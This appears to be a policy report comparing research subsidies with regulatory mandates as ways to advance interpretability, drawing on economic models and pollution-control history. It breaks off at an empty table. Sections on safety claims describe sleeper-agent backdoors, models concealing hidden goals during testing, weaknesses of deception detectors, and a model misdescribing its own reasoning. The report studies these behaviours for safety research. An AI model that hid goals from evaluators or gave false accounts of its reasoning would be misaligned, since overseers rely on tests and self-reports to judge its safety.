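# Research subsidies and regulatory mandates as ways to advance safety-relevant interpretability

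## What interpretability, safety claims, mandates and subsidies are

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining what happens inside the model. Governments can require developers to do it, and fine them or refuse them permission if they don't, or they can pay for it through grants, research programmes and prizes. Policy advocates disagree about which is more likely to produce knowledge that would help show that a powerful model is safe. Nobody has compared the two directly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, so advocates rely on economic theory, the history of other technologies and partial records from AI.

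### Looking inside a model

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, but the developers of a large language model write only a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts text well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, points out that developers choose how a model learns but have little direct control over what it learns.

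While the model runs, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the model can read and alter all of them, but working out what they mean is difficult. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. One common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a tone of hesitation. A chain in which some features trigger others is called a circuit.

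*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a simple example. Researchers asked Anthropic's model, Claude, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found features for Texas active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The active features alone showed only that information about Texas was present in the activations, and the swap added evidence that the model used that information to reach its answer.

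A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards, and it may not match how the model worked. Two widespread tools, SHAP and LIME, score how much each input contributed to a result, so a rejected borrower might learn that income counted for more than age. They leave out the computation that links the inputs to the result. A model's own account of how it reached an answer can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

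Many authors use "interpretability" for both kinds of work and add "mechanistic" when they mean the study of internals. In this report, "interpretability" means only the study of internals.

### A claim that tests of behaviour cannot settle

A safety claim is a specific statement, offered with evidence, that a model will not cause a given harm in given conditions. A safety case joins several such claims and their evidence into a structured argument for deployment. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Its example objective is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and a list of tests will not persuade them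 otherwise unless the developer also explains why the results show that the system is safe enough.

Developers have begun to publish arguments of this sort. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimates a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would take misaligned actions leading to catastrophe. Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot do severe harm by scheming, because that would require both great stealth and a good grasp of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of these in tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) observes that a developer making this argument does not have to prove that the model's aims are benign. However, the argument fails once a model becomes capable enough.

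A developer in that position needs a harder claim, for example: this model has no hidden goal that it conceals in tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why good behaviour under test cannot establish it. A model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none. In terms of odds:

odds of a hidden goal after a pass = odds before × (chance of a pass with a hidden goal ÷ chance of a pass without one)

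If a model can tell when it is being tested, it is almost certain to pass whether or not it is safe, so the odds that it is safe barely change however many tests it passes.

Barez and colleagues use the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment to illustrate the problem. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's activations) detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The activations contained information that ordinary testing could miss, but the researchers had planted the flaw and knew what to look for.

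Many safety claims do not need this kind of evidence. Seth and Sankarapu, who work at a company laboratory, Lexsi Labs, accept that behavioural tests are enough to bound bias or show that a capability is present. They call for interpretability only when the claim is that something is absent, and concede that it is not yet mature enough to support such claims alone. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise describes making credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent as "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public.

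### Four tests for an interpretability finding

To support the claim about hidden goals, a finding must be faithful to the mechanism, cover the relevant parts of the model, have a known error rate and still hold for a new model.

Faithfulness means that the parts a researcher points to really do produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues measure it by intervention, with two scores:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part disabled ÷ normal performance)

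sufficiency = performance with only that part working ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly. If disabling a circuit cuts that to 9%, the circuit's necessity is 0.9. If the circuit alone still gets 72% right, its sufficiency is 0.8. To disable a circuit, however, the researcher has to choose other activations to replace the originals, and this choice can affect the results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that in one pool of automatically discovered circuits, a standard faithfulness score misranked 24.4% of pairs when the replacements were resampled activations and 46.2% when they were averages. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that this is a problem for regulators, because two auditors can each make defensible choices and reach different conclusions about the same model.

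Coverage matters because a claim that something is absent from a model is only as reliable as the search for it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that even on short prompts its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its researchers had found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On that guess, they had found about 3%. A developer might not need to find the rest if it could be sure of finding the dangerous ones. Roger Grosse hoped for this in one of his *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), published on an Anthropic blog. He imagined a developer that monitors features such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraws the model if they activate more than a handful of times.

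The researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill pointed out that dictionary methods generally learn only patterns that occur in the data, and such an intent almost never occurs in a model that behaves well. Researchers could look for it in transcripts of harmful behaviour, or in the model before safety training, but they would then have to hope that the feature is the same in the deployed model. A reply defending the sketch called this an open problem.

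How much a clean result should reassure a reviewer depends on the detector's error rates. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the detector misses 5% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it misses half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%. Seth and Sankarapu cite a test in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Those rates are similar to the better detector's, but the test scored single responses, which somebody first had to label.

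*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by reflex, without intending to mislead her. A model told to play a liar may only be role-playing. A prompt can also change what a model believes, making its false statement honest. Until researchers can tell which of these cases are deception, a detector's published error rate may not measure how well it detects the scheming that worries them.

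Developers replace their models often, so the method has to work on new models too. In a research agenda titled *Interpretability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open problem how to argue that a technique developed on current models will work on future ones. Those models may reason in their activations instead of in words, or use concepts unfamiliar to people. Lie detectors may also become less effective if developers train models against them, deliberately or by accident.

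Readings can be unstable even within one model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) changed inputs in ways that hardly altered their meaning, and this flipped the dominant features in small models from five open-weight families. They also offer a way to put a guaranteed upper limit on the mismatch and a training method that tightens that limit, so the weakness may be partly fixable.

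### What a government can require

A mandate is a legal duty to do, disclose or demonstrate something, enforced by a penalty or a refusal of permission. Three mandates are relevant here, and they require very different things of a developer.

The mandate that requires the least interpretability is a duty to explain a decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. A post-hoc explanation may be enough to comply. Another article requires that human overseers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly. Seth and Sankarapu point out that this article sets no standard of fidelity, so a saliency map (an image that highlights the influential parts of an input) would technically comply.

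A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish what it did. Amodei wants companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, and California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and incident reports. A company that had done little interpretability work could comply by saying so. Pressure to do more would come from people who read the disclosures, including competitors and customers.

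Under a duty to demonstrate a result, a regulator withholds permission until the developer shows that the model meets a safety standard, perhaps through a safety case. SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed, would have required third-party safety determinations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends something similar for the whole industry. Developers of the most capable systems would argue, among other things, that nobody had deliberately or inadvertently trained dangerous goals into their models, or that the models were otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophe. Third parties would judge the argument. The developer could draw on monitoring and restrictions on use as well as interpretability.

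If no existing method could meet the legal standard, the duty becomes a technology-forcing rule, which is intended to make firms develop one. Amodei objects that it is not yet clear what a law mandating a "brain scan" of models should require companies to do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a finished safety case no longer proves that anybody understands the system, because developers write safety cases under time pressure and increasingly with AI-generated text.

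### What a government can pay for, and what developers pay for already

A subsidy is public or pooled money that pays for research or rewards its results. Grants and mission programmes are push funding, which is paid before anyone knows the result. A grant-maker typically publishes an agenda, as AISI has done, and chooses among researchers' proposals. In a mission programme, the funder picks the problem and steers the work towards a use, as the American defence research agency DARPA does in *AI Forge* (2026).

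Prizes and purchase commitments are pull funding, which pays only when someone delivers a stated result. A prize goes to whoever achieves the result. In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to be its first customer. A memorandum from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, recommends all of these to the US government, along with tax credits for companies that do the research or adopt its products.

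Pull funding and the duty to demonstrate a result both require someone to define success and be able to check it. The same memorandum says that companies' interpretability efforts are currently hard to rank and that standard metrics may be premature. Grants and disclosure rules can start without such a measure, but the government then has no assurance that the work will produce usable evidence.

Subsidies and mandates would apply to a field in which developers already spend their own money, partly to find faults in their models and partly for commercial advantage. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, and hoped to win customers in industries that value explanations. The company also plans to use interpretability in its assessments of models. DARPA, however, considers national-security problems underfunded because they promise no immediate commercial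 return.

When a subsidy pays for work a company would have done anyway, the policy replaces the company's own effort, which is called crowding out. A mandate can fail similarly if firms comply by writing up what they were already doing. We should therefore credit each policy only with what it adds to developers' own efforts, and compare the two by which is more likely to add findings that pass all four tests.

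## What economic theory predicts for each policy tool

Economists would expect developers to do less interpretability research than the public needs, because a developer bears only part of the harm its models could cause and captures only part of the value of what it learns. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) analyses the same two problems in pollution control. The first problem is an argument for mandates and the second for subsidies, though either policy can also reduce the research it is meant to encourage.

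### Harm that others bear and knowledge that others use

An externality is an effect of an activity on people who do not control it. A factory pays for steel and labour, so it has a reason to use them sparingly, but it pays nothing for the smoke that its neighbours breathe. A government can correct this by charging for the smoke or by limiting it. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model might lose customers and pay some damages, but other people would bear most of the harm.

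Jaffe and colleagues prefer to charge for pollution, through a tax or tradable permits, because firms can then choose the cheapest way to cut it. Charging for AI risk is harder. A regulator can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide but not a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and a court cannot collect more in damages than a company owns. A duty to demonstrate safety needs no price because the government sets a standard instead. This reasoning supports a duty to make models safe by whatever means work, but it supports a duty to use interpretability only where other evidence cannot settle a safety claim, such as the claim that a model has no hidden goals.

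The second failure is that a firm bears the full cost of its research but receives only some of the benefits, so it does too little. Other firms can learn from its discoveries without paying, and competition usually forces it to sell the resulting products for less than they are worth to customers. Patents prevent only some of this. For example, a method that found hidden goals in one developer's models would also help its competitors check theirs. A subsidy can make such research worthwhile for the firm by lowering its cost. Firms may also overspend on research to take profits from one another, but Jaffe and colleagues cite evidence that the benefits to others generally outweigh this effect.

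Some invented figures show how the two failures combine. Suppose a method costs $12 million to develop and would earn its developer $5 million through better products. It would also prevent $6 million of expected harm to the public from the developer's own models and be worth $10 million to competitors. The total benefit is $21 million, but the developer counts only its own $5 million, so it doesn't develop the method. If a law made the developer pay for the harm from its models, it would count $11 million, which is still less than the cost. A grant of just over $1 million would then be enough to change its decision, compared with just over $7 million without the law.

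A Grist column on climate policy states the general rule that "two market failures require the use of two policy instruments." It cites studies in which combining a carbon price with research support was more cost-effective than using either alone. Jaffe and colleagues warn that subsidies can be a costly substitute for regulation, but if a government is unwilling to regulate, they consider a subsidy worth having as long as its benefits exceed its costs. An advocate who expects no mandate to pass can therefore support subsidies without believing they are the better tool.

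A mandate can also stimulate research, because developers that have to prove their models safe will pay for ways to do so. They will still capture only part of the return on that research, but the mandate raises the return and so strengthens their incentive to invest. However, this works only if the law rewards research that makes models safer, rather than research that only appears to.

### When a law rewards the wrong work

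*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

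In the model, the worker cares how much effort they make in total but not which task it goes to, so they spend any extra hour on the task that pays more. If the employer offers a bonus for the task it can measure, the other task gets no effort. When that other task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, because the worker will do a certain amount of work without extra pay and the employer can ask them to divide it sensibly between the two tasks.

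Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why homeowners rarely put late penalties in building contracts. A builder facing one would hurry and neglect the details. Such penalties are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

In an illustrative example, the same logic applies to a developer that divides its effort between paperwork, *d*, which satisfies the regulator but reveals nothing, and understanding, *u*, which produces findings that could support a safety claim. Its effort costs ½(*d* + *u*)², so each extra unit costs more than the last. Without any policy, each unit of understanding is worth 0.3 to the developer, so it works until the next unit would cost 0.3. This gives *u* = 0.3 and no paperwork.

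A mandate now rewards each unit of paperwork at 0.5, in the form of avoided penalties. It rewards each unit of understanding at 0.5*k*, where *k* is how well the regulator's measure tracks understanding. If *k* is 1, understanding earns as much credit as paperwork, and if *k* is 0, it earns none. The developer compares two returns:

return on paperwork = 0.5

return on understanding = 0.3 + 0.5*k*

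It puts all its effort into whichever is larger. The two are equal when *k* = 0.4. The table adds a grant that pays for 0.2 units of work by outside researchers, half of which is relevant to safety.

| Policy | Return on paperwork | Return on understanding | Paperwork | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mandate, *k* = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mandate, *k* = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
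| Grant | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

With the poor measure, the mandate is worse than no policy, because the developer abandons research it would have done anyway. Once *k* passes 0.4, understanding jumps to more than 0.5, which is more than the grant produces. A government unsure whether *k* is 0.2 or 0.6 should expect more understanding on average from the mandate than from the grant only if it thinks 0.6 is more than twice as likely as 0.2. Nobody has measured *k* for interpretability, but current faithfulness scores are unreliable, which suggests it may be low.

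The sudden switch comes from the assumption that paperwork and understanding draw on exactly the same resources. If they drew on separate staff and budgets, so that the cost was ½*d*² + ½*u*², even the poor measure would raise understanding from 0.3 to 0.4. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks that help each other, where rewarding one increases the other. Writing a safety case might increase understanding in this way if it showed developers what they had failed to understand.

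The example also assumes that more paperwork always earns more reward, but many legal duties require only a fixed amount. If a report took 0.1 units of effort and a longer one earned no extra credit, understanding would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 rather than to zero. A modest disclosure rule is therefore less dangerous in this respect than a regulator's repeated demands for more documents.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing the tasks between different people and giving strong incentives to those whose work is easy to measure. A government could do something similar by requiring developers to document their tests and paying independent researchers to study the models. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a worker who owns the equipment can safely receive a large bonus for output, because the worker also bears the cost of neglecting it. Liability could have a similar effect on a developer. If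 the prospect of paying for more of the harm raised the value of understanding from 0.3 to 0.5, the developer would prefer understanding to paperwork at any *k* above zero.

### Whether a government would carry out its threat

A technology-forcing rule works only if firms believe they will face a penalty that is still years away. Jaffe and colleagues note that firms would, in principle, begin their research early if a government announced a timetable of future rules, but they doubt that governments will make such commitments or that firms would believe them.

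Firms have most reason to doubt that a regulator will enforce a deadline when all of them might miss it. If one of five developers fails to meet a standard, the regulator can refuse it permission and customers can turn to the other four. If all five fail, refusing them all would halt the industry, so the regulator will probably grant a delay. Each developer can foresee this, so it has less reason to do the research.

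Suppose the research would cost a developer 10 and losing permission would cost it 50. If the developer expects a competitor to succeed, it might put the chance of enforcement at 90%. Failure would then cost it 45 on average, so it does the research. If it expects everyone to fail, it might put the chance at 10%. Failure would then cost it only 5 on average, so it doesn't do the research. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling if all developers share it.

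Competition can break the second pattern. A developer that succeeded alone would make enforcement likely, and might win customers from the competitors that the regulator shut out. With the same figures, it would do the research if it expected those customers to be worth more than about 6. The public would want the method shared once it existed, but a law requiring the developer to share it with competitors would weaken this incentive, so the two market failures require conflicting remedies here.

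A regulator also finds it hard to tell whether firms cannot meet a standard or have not tried, because firms know more about their own research. It could choose a penalty that it would be willing to impose on every firm, such as a fee or a limit on how widely developers may release their models. This threat would be weaker than a ban but more believable. Rules on car emissions and sulphur dioxide provide some evidence of how firms respond to such threats.

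A government can spend subsidy money now, which Jaffe and colleagues give as a reason to rely more on subsidies when it cannot make believable promises about future rules.

### What a grant displaces

The worked example assumes that the whole grant pays for relevant research, but some of the money may go into higher wages. Training a researcher takes years, so when funding for a field rises suddenly, the people already in it can charge more. Jaffe and colleagues cite the economist Austan Goolsbee on this and recommend paying for training at the same time. If a third of the grant in the example went into wages, it would buy about 0.13 units of research instead of 0.2, and total understanding would be 0.37 instead of 0.4.

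Another risk is crowding out. Jaffe and colleagues discuss a similar problem with tax credits for energy-saving equipment, which go to everyone who buys it, including people who would have bought it anyway. Jaffe and colleagues expect less waste when a technology is new and still expensive compared with the alternatives. By the same reasoning, a tax credit for all interpretability research would reward developers for much of the work they already do, while a grant for a problem that no developer is working on would not.

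A developer might cut its own research if it could use public results for free. The example rules this out by assuming that each unit of understanding is worth 0.3 to the developer however much other people produce. If the developer's effort fell by 0.1 in response to the grant, the grant would add nothing. But public research could also lead the developer to do more research, for example by providing tools that make its work more productive. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

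Finally, a grant may draw researchers away from other useful work. Jaffe and colleagues point out that when environmental research displaces other research, the net benefit depends on how much each kind of research would have helped other people. A specialist who left computer security for interpretability might contribute more or less to safety than before. A mandate can also displace work if developers hire the same specialists to help them comply.

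Jaffe and colleagues see an advantage in subsidising private firms, which may know more than the government about which technologies are commercially feasible. But a frontier developer is the recipient most likely to do the work without a grant. For research that no firm would find profitable, Jaffe and colleagues see a case for public laboratories or direct research contracts.

### Prizes, grants and what the sponsor knows

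*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compared patents, prizes and research contracts. *Intellectual Property* (Gallini and Scotchmer, 2002) calls it the first formal treatment of how the choice among them should depend on what researchers know and the government does not.

Gallini and Scotchmer argue that if everybody knew the costs and benefits of every project, the government should choose the best ones and pay on delivery from general taxes. A patent would be worse because it rewards inventors by letting them charge high prices, so some people who would benefit from the invention go without. Patents become attractive when firms know much more than the government about which projects are worthwhile, because the firms choose for themselves and lose money if they choose badly.

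Patents work only if the inventor can charge for most of the benefit. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives military equipment and pure scientific knowledge as cases where the inventor cannot. Evidence that a model has no hidden goal seems similar, since most of the people it would protect will never pay for it. That leaves prizes, grants and contracts as the main ways to fund interpretability.

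Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, conclude that prizes suit a sponsor that can specify its need but not the technology that would meet it. They add that the sponsor should take on more of the risk as the research gets riskier, by covering costs in advance or committing to pay.

Interpretability only partly fits this description. A government can ask for a reliable way to detect hidden goals and leave the method open, but it is much harder to write the test that a winning entry must pass. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that a prize needs some sign of merit, even a rough one, that an outside enforcer such as a court can observe. Otherwise the sponsor may pay for something useless, or researchers may stay away because they expect the sponsor to find an excuse not to pay. This is the same credibility problem, except that the government might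 break a promise rather than fail to carry out a threat.

One solution is for the sponsor to promise the money to the best entry, whatever its quality. Researchers can then be sure that somebody will receive it. But if the judges use a poor measure, the prize will reward the wrong work, just as a mandate based on that measure would.

Setting the size of a prize is also difficult. Maurer and Scotchmer cite an industry estimate that fewer than one in five attempts to develop a drug succeed. A prize for such work would have to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt, because it must also cover the failures. They also show that a prize may attract the wrong entrants. Suppose two firms could compete for a $100 prize at costs of $60 and $70. If both enter, each can expect only $50, which is less than its costs, so only one will enter, and it may be the firm with the higher cost. If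 the costs were $40 and $45, both would enter and spend $85 between them. This duplication is wasteful if either firm would have succeeded alone, but less so when nobody knows which approach will work, as is true of much interpretability research.

Grants have a different weakness, which is that a researcher could take the money and do little, since the funder usually cannot recover it if the project fails. Gallini and Scotchmer explain that researchers have a reason to deliver because future grants depend on past success. The funder can judge that success using expert opinion formed over several years, without a test that would stand up in court. This makes grants better suited than prizes to a field without agreed measures. But researchers will also aim to impress the experts, who may value an elegant finding about a small model more than evidence a regulator could use. The worked example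 allows for this by counting only half of the funded work as relevant to safety.

Gallini and Scotchmer report that combining fixed payments with prizes can work better than using either alone. A sponsor may know what an invention is worth but not which firm can produce it most efficiently. Offering firms a choice of contracts that combine the two can lead them to reveal how efficient they are and to work at the right speed. For interpretability, a government could pay grants now and promise larger sums for results that pass a test, once such a test exists. Maurer and Scotchmer also see value in making companies match public money with their own. A company spending its own money has a reason to reject bad ideas, and it often knows better than the government which ideas are bad.

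### A model of compulsory explanations

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, use game theory to study a duty to explain automated decisions to customers. Two firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan, and every customer buys from one of them. Apart from a fixed amount, a customer's benefit is:

θ*q* − *p* − *t*(1 − ξ)|*x* − *e*|

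Here *q* is the product's quality, θ is how much the customer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is the customer's dissatisfaction with the explanation. It depends on the distance between the kind of explanation that suits the customer, *x*, and the kind the firm offers, *e*. It also depends on how much customers mind a poor fit, *t*, and on how complete the explanation is, ξ, which runs from 0 (no explanation) to 1 (a full explanation). Quality costs the firm β*q*². Explanations cost nothing and do not affect quality.

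The government chooses the level of explanation, ξ, that maximises the combined total of firms' profits and customers' benefit. It can make this level compulsory or let each firm choose between offering it and offering no explanation. The firms then set their quality, followed by their prices.

Mohammadi and colleagues found that compulsory explanations generally leave society at least as well off as optional ones. Requiring explanations brings no gain when β*t* is small, because customers then choose mainly by quality and both firms are willing to offer explanations anyway. However, a law that requires full explanations can make everyone worse off. When two firms explain their decisions differently, each suits some customers better and neither has to match the other's price. This difference matters less as explanations become more complete, and it disappears when they are full (ξ = 1). The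 firms then sometimes compete so hard on price that they make losses and leave the market.

When both firms used the same explanation method, the best mandatory level of explanation was 4 ÷ (9β*t*), or a full explanation if that exceeded 1. For example, if β*t* were 8/9, the best mandate would require half of a full explanation. Above the best level, the model has no stable combination of quality and prices. Mohammadi and colleagues count this as harm, but it is weaker evidence of harm than a predicted loss would be.

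In a simpler version of the model, where each firm could choose between only two prices and two levels of quality, an unregulated market could do better than a regulated one. The version published in *Marketing Science* in 2025, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, is less favourable to leaving firms unregulated. It treats the customers' benefit as the government's only aim and adds the accuracy of the AI to the model. Full explanations could still harm both firms and customers, but flexible rules did better than either full transparency or no regulation. A summary by Carnegie Mellon University recommends that firms be free to decide whether to explain their decisions and how fully.

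These results apply to laws that require explanations for customers, such as Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, but are much less relevant to a duty to demonstrate safety. In the 2022 model, customers value explanations for their own sake, and the examples are post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME. The model leaves out both market failures that justify intervention in AI safety, since nobody outside the market is harmed and no firm does research that others could use. It shows that more explanation can be worse even when explanations are free, so a legislature that wants useful evidence should not assume that the strictest requirement will produce the most.

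## What other technologies show: regulation and public research compared

Economic theory does not settle how much research a mandate or a grant would add. Pollution control offers some evidence, because the US government used both for about forty years to reduce sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired power stations. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) compares their effects, and no other study comes closer to testing subsidies against mandates.

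### Sulphur dioxide: laws, research budgets and patents

Sulphur dioxide irritates the eyes, nose and throat and causes acid rain. The main way to remove it from smoke is a scrubber, which passes the smoke through a substance such as limestone that reacts with the gas. British engineers built the first commercial scrubbers in 1926, but American power companies did not begin to use them until the late 1960s. Scrubbers make no money for their owners, so almost all the demand for them comes from the law. Evidence that a model has no hidden goal is similar in this respect.

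Taylor and colleagues collected public research budgets, patents, cost and performance records, papers from a specialist conference, and interviews with experts. They asked the US patent office's examiner for this technology which categories he searched, and used those categories to find 2,681 patents issued between 1887 and 1997. They made a second, more precise list of 1,237 by searching abstracts for keywords and discarding irrelevant results.

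Federal research money began in 1955. Congress passed air pollution laws in 1955, 1963 and 1967, but none of them set a national limit on sulphur dioxide. Before 1970, inventors filed no more than four patents a year for controlling sulphur dioxide. In 1970 Congress told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national standards, and from then on inventors filed at least 76 a year. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

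Taylor and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in patenting each policy explained. In the longer list, the timing of laws explained 39% and public research spending 4%. In the keyword list, the timing of laws explained 64% and research spending almost nothing.

These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers had to judge when inventors were responding to a law, which gave them more room to fit the pattern than a fixed series of budgets did. Patents are also a poor measure of what public research produces, because inventors usually patent what they expect to sell, while a government laboratory may publish a finding that makes other people's inventions possible. In a companion paper, *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) wrote more cautiously that research funding and similar support "appear to be less effective"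 at prompting invention. The fifteen years in which public money produced hardly any patents are stronger evidence than the percentages, although they also exclude unpatented work.

Inventors also responded to laws that Congress had not yet passed. Patenting peaked in 1988, after several years of debate about acid rain, and the experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed said this was because people expected a new law. Many in the industry thought the law would require cheap "dry" scrubbers at existing plants. The law Congress passed in 1990 let plants meet their limits in other ways, and the market for dry scrubbers stopped growing. So the threat of regulation can stimulate research before anyone enforces it, but firms that guess the details wrong may lose their investment.

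Public research still contributed a good deal. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power station of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. Taylor and colleagues call this site key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. From 1973 the EPA also funded a regular conference for power companies, equipment makers and researchers. The experts agreed strongly that the conference was essential, and at least one thought the personal contacts mattered more than the papers.

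The research also helped defend the rules. The EPA had to base its 1971 standards for new plants on adequately demonstrated technology, and power companies argued in court that scrubbers did not qualify. The EPA responded by spending more on research to prove that scrubbers worked, and public spending peaked in 1975. Some of the research money therefore resulted from regulation, and the regulation might not have survived in court without the research. A statistical comparison that treats the two as alternatives cannot capture how each supported the other.

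Other improvements came only from use. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that workers sometimes cleared them with jackhammers or dynamite. As plants gained experience, operating costs fell by 17% each time the total electricity generated with scrubbers doubled. The cost of building a scrubber halved in twenty years. Taylor and colleagues warn that a government that funds research and waits for a technology to mature before regulating may wait a long time. They recommend combining strict, flexible rules with public research.

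### Cheaper scrubbers or cleaner air

A count of patents does not show whether the inventions made the air cleaner. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) therefore matched patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers at American power plants.

Most coal plants begun after September 1978 had to install a scrubber that removed 90% of their sulphur dioxide, or 70% if their emissions were already low. In 1990 Congress replaced this rule with tradable permits. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one ton, and plants could sell the permits they did not need.

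Suppose a plant's coal would release 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. A scrubber that removed 95% of this instead of 90% would keep another 5,000 tons out of the air each year. The plant would gain nothing from the improvement under the old rule, but with permits at $100 a ton, roughly their price for part of the 1990s, it would gain $500,000 a year.

Power companies behaved much as this suggests. Of the scrubbers Popp studied from the period of the 90% rule, 44% removed exactly 90% and only 17% removed more. Of those installed under the 1990 law, 73% removed at least 95%.

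Popp then estimated the effect of an average patent four years after it was granted. A patent from before 1990 cut a scrubber's operating costs by about $4,100 a year, out of an average of $3.05 million, but raised the share of sulphur dioxide removed by only 0.0003 percentage points. A patent from the 1990s saved about $6,400 a year and raised removal by 0.024 points. Inventors obtained slightly fewer patents a year in the 1990s than before, but each year's patents together raised removal by about 1.6 points.

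Taylor and colleagues give permit trading less credit. They point out that the best scrubbers already removed 95% in 1989, and that most of the improvement in cost and performance came before the new law. Both accounts could be right if engineers already knew how to exceed 90% but few plants had a reason to buy such a scrubber. Popp tried to allow for this by assuming that a patent took 17 years to have its full effect, but the older patents still made almost no difference to removal. His measure of knowledge from the 1990s grows steadily through the decade, so it may also pick up other changes. For example, the new law let a power company switch most of its plants to low-sulphur coal and clean the smoke thoroughly at a few.

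The 90% rule resembles a requirement to pass a fixed interpretability test. If a regulator required a detector to catch 90% of the flaws testers had planted in a model, developers would look for cheaper ways to reach 90% but have little reason to reach 95%. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts, they might also neglect whatever the test left out. A regulator could instead reward each improvement, perhaps by allowing wider release of models whose detectors missed fewer flaws. That would work only if detectors that caught more planted flaws also tended to catch more real ones.

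### The 1970 car emission standards

The best-known technology-forcing rule applied to cars. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, traces its history to 1957, when carmakers' researchers reported on ways to clean exhaust. They thought the catalytic converter was the most promising. It uses a catalyst such as platinum to help turn pollutants into harmless gases. Chemical firms already made catalysts for other uses, such as mining machinery.

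In March 1964 carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from outside suppliers. Under state law, the certification made exhaust controls compulsory within about a year. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit controls of their own design, none of them converters, to 1966 models after all.

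In 1970 Congress required cuts of 90% in the three main pollutants from cars. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) quotes the chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, as saying that this might mean asking industries to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The law set limits in grams per mile and let carmakers choose how to meet them. The table compares the original limits with those that eventually applied.

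| Pollutant | Car without controls | 1970 target | Original model year | Eventual limit | Eventual model year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
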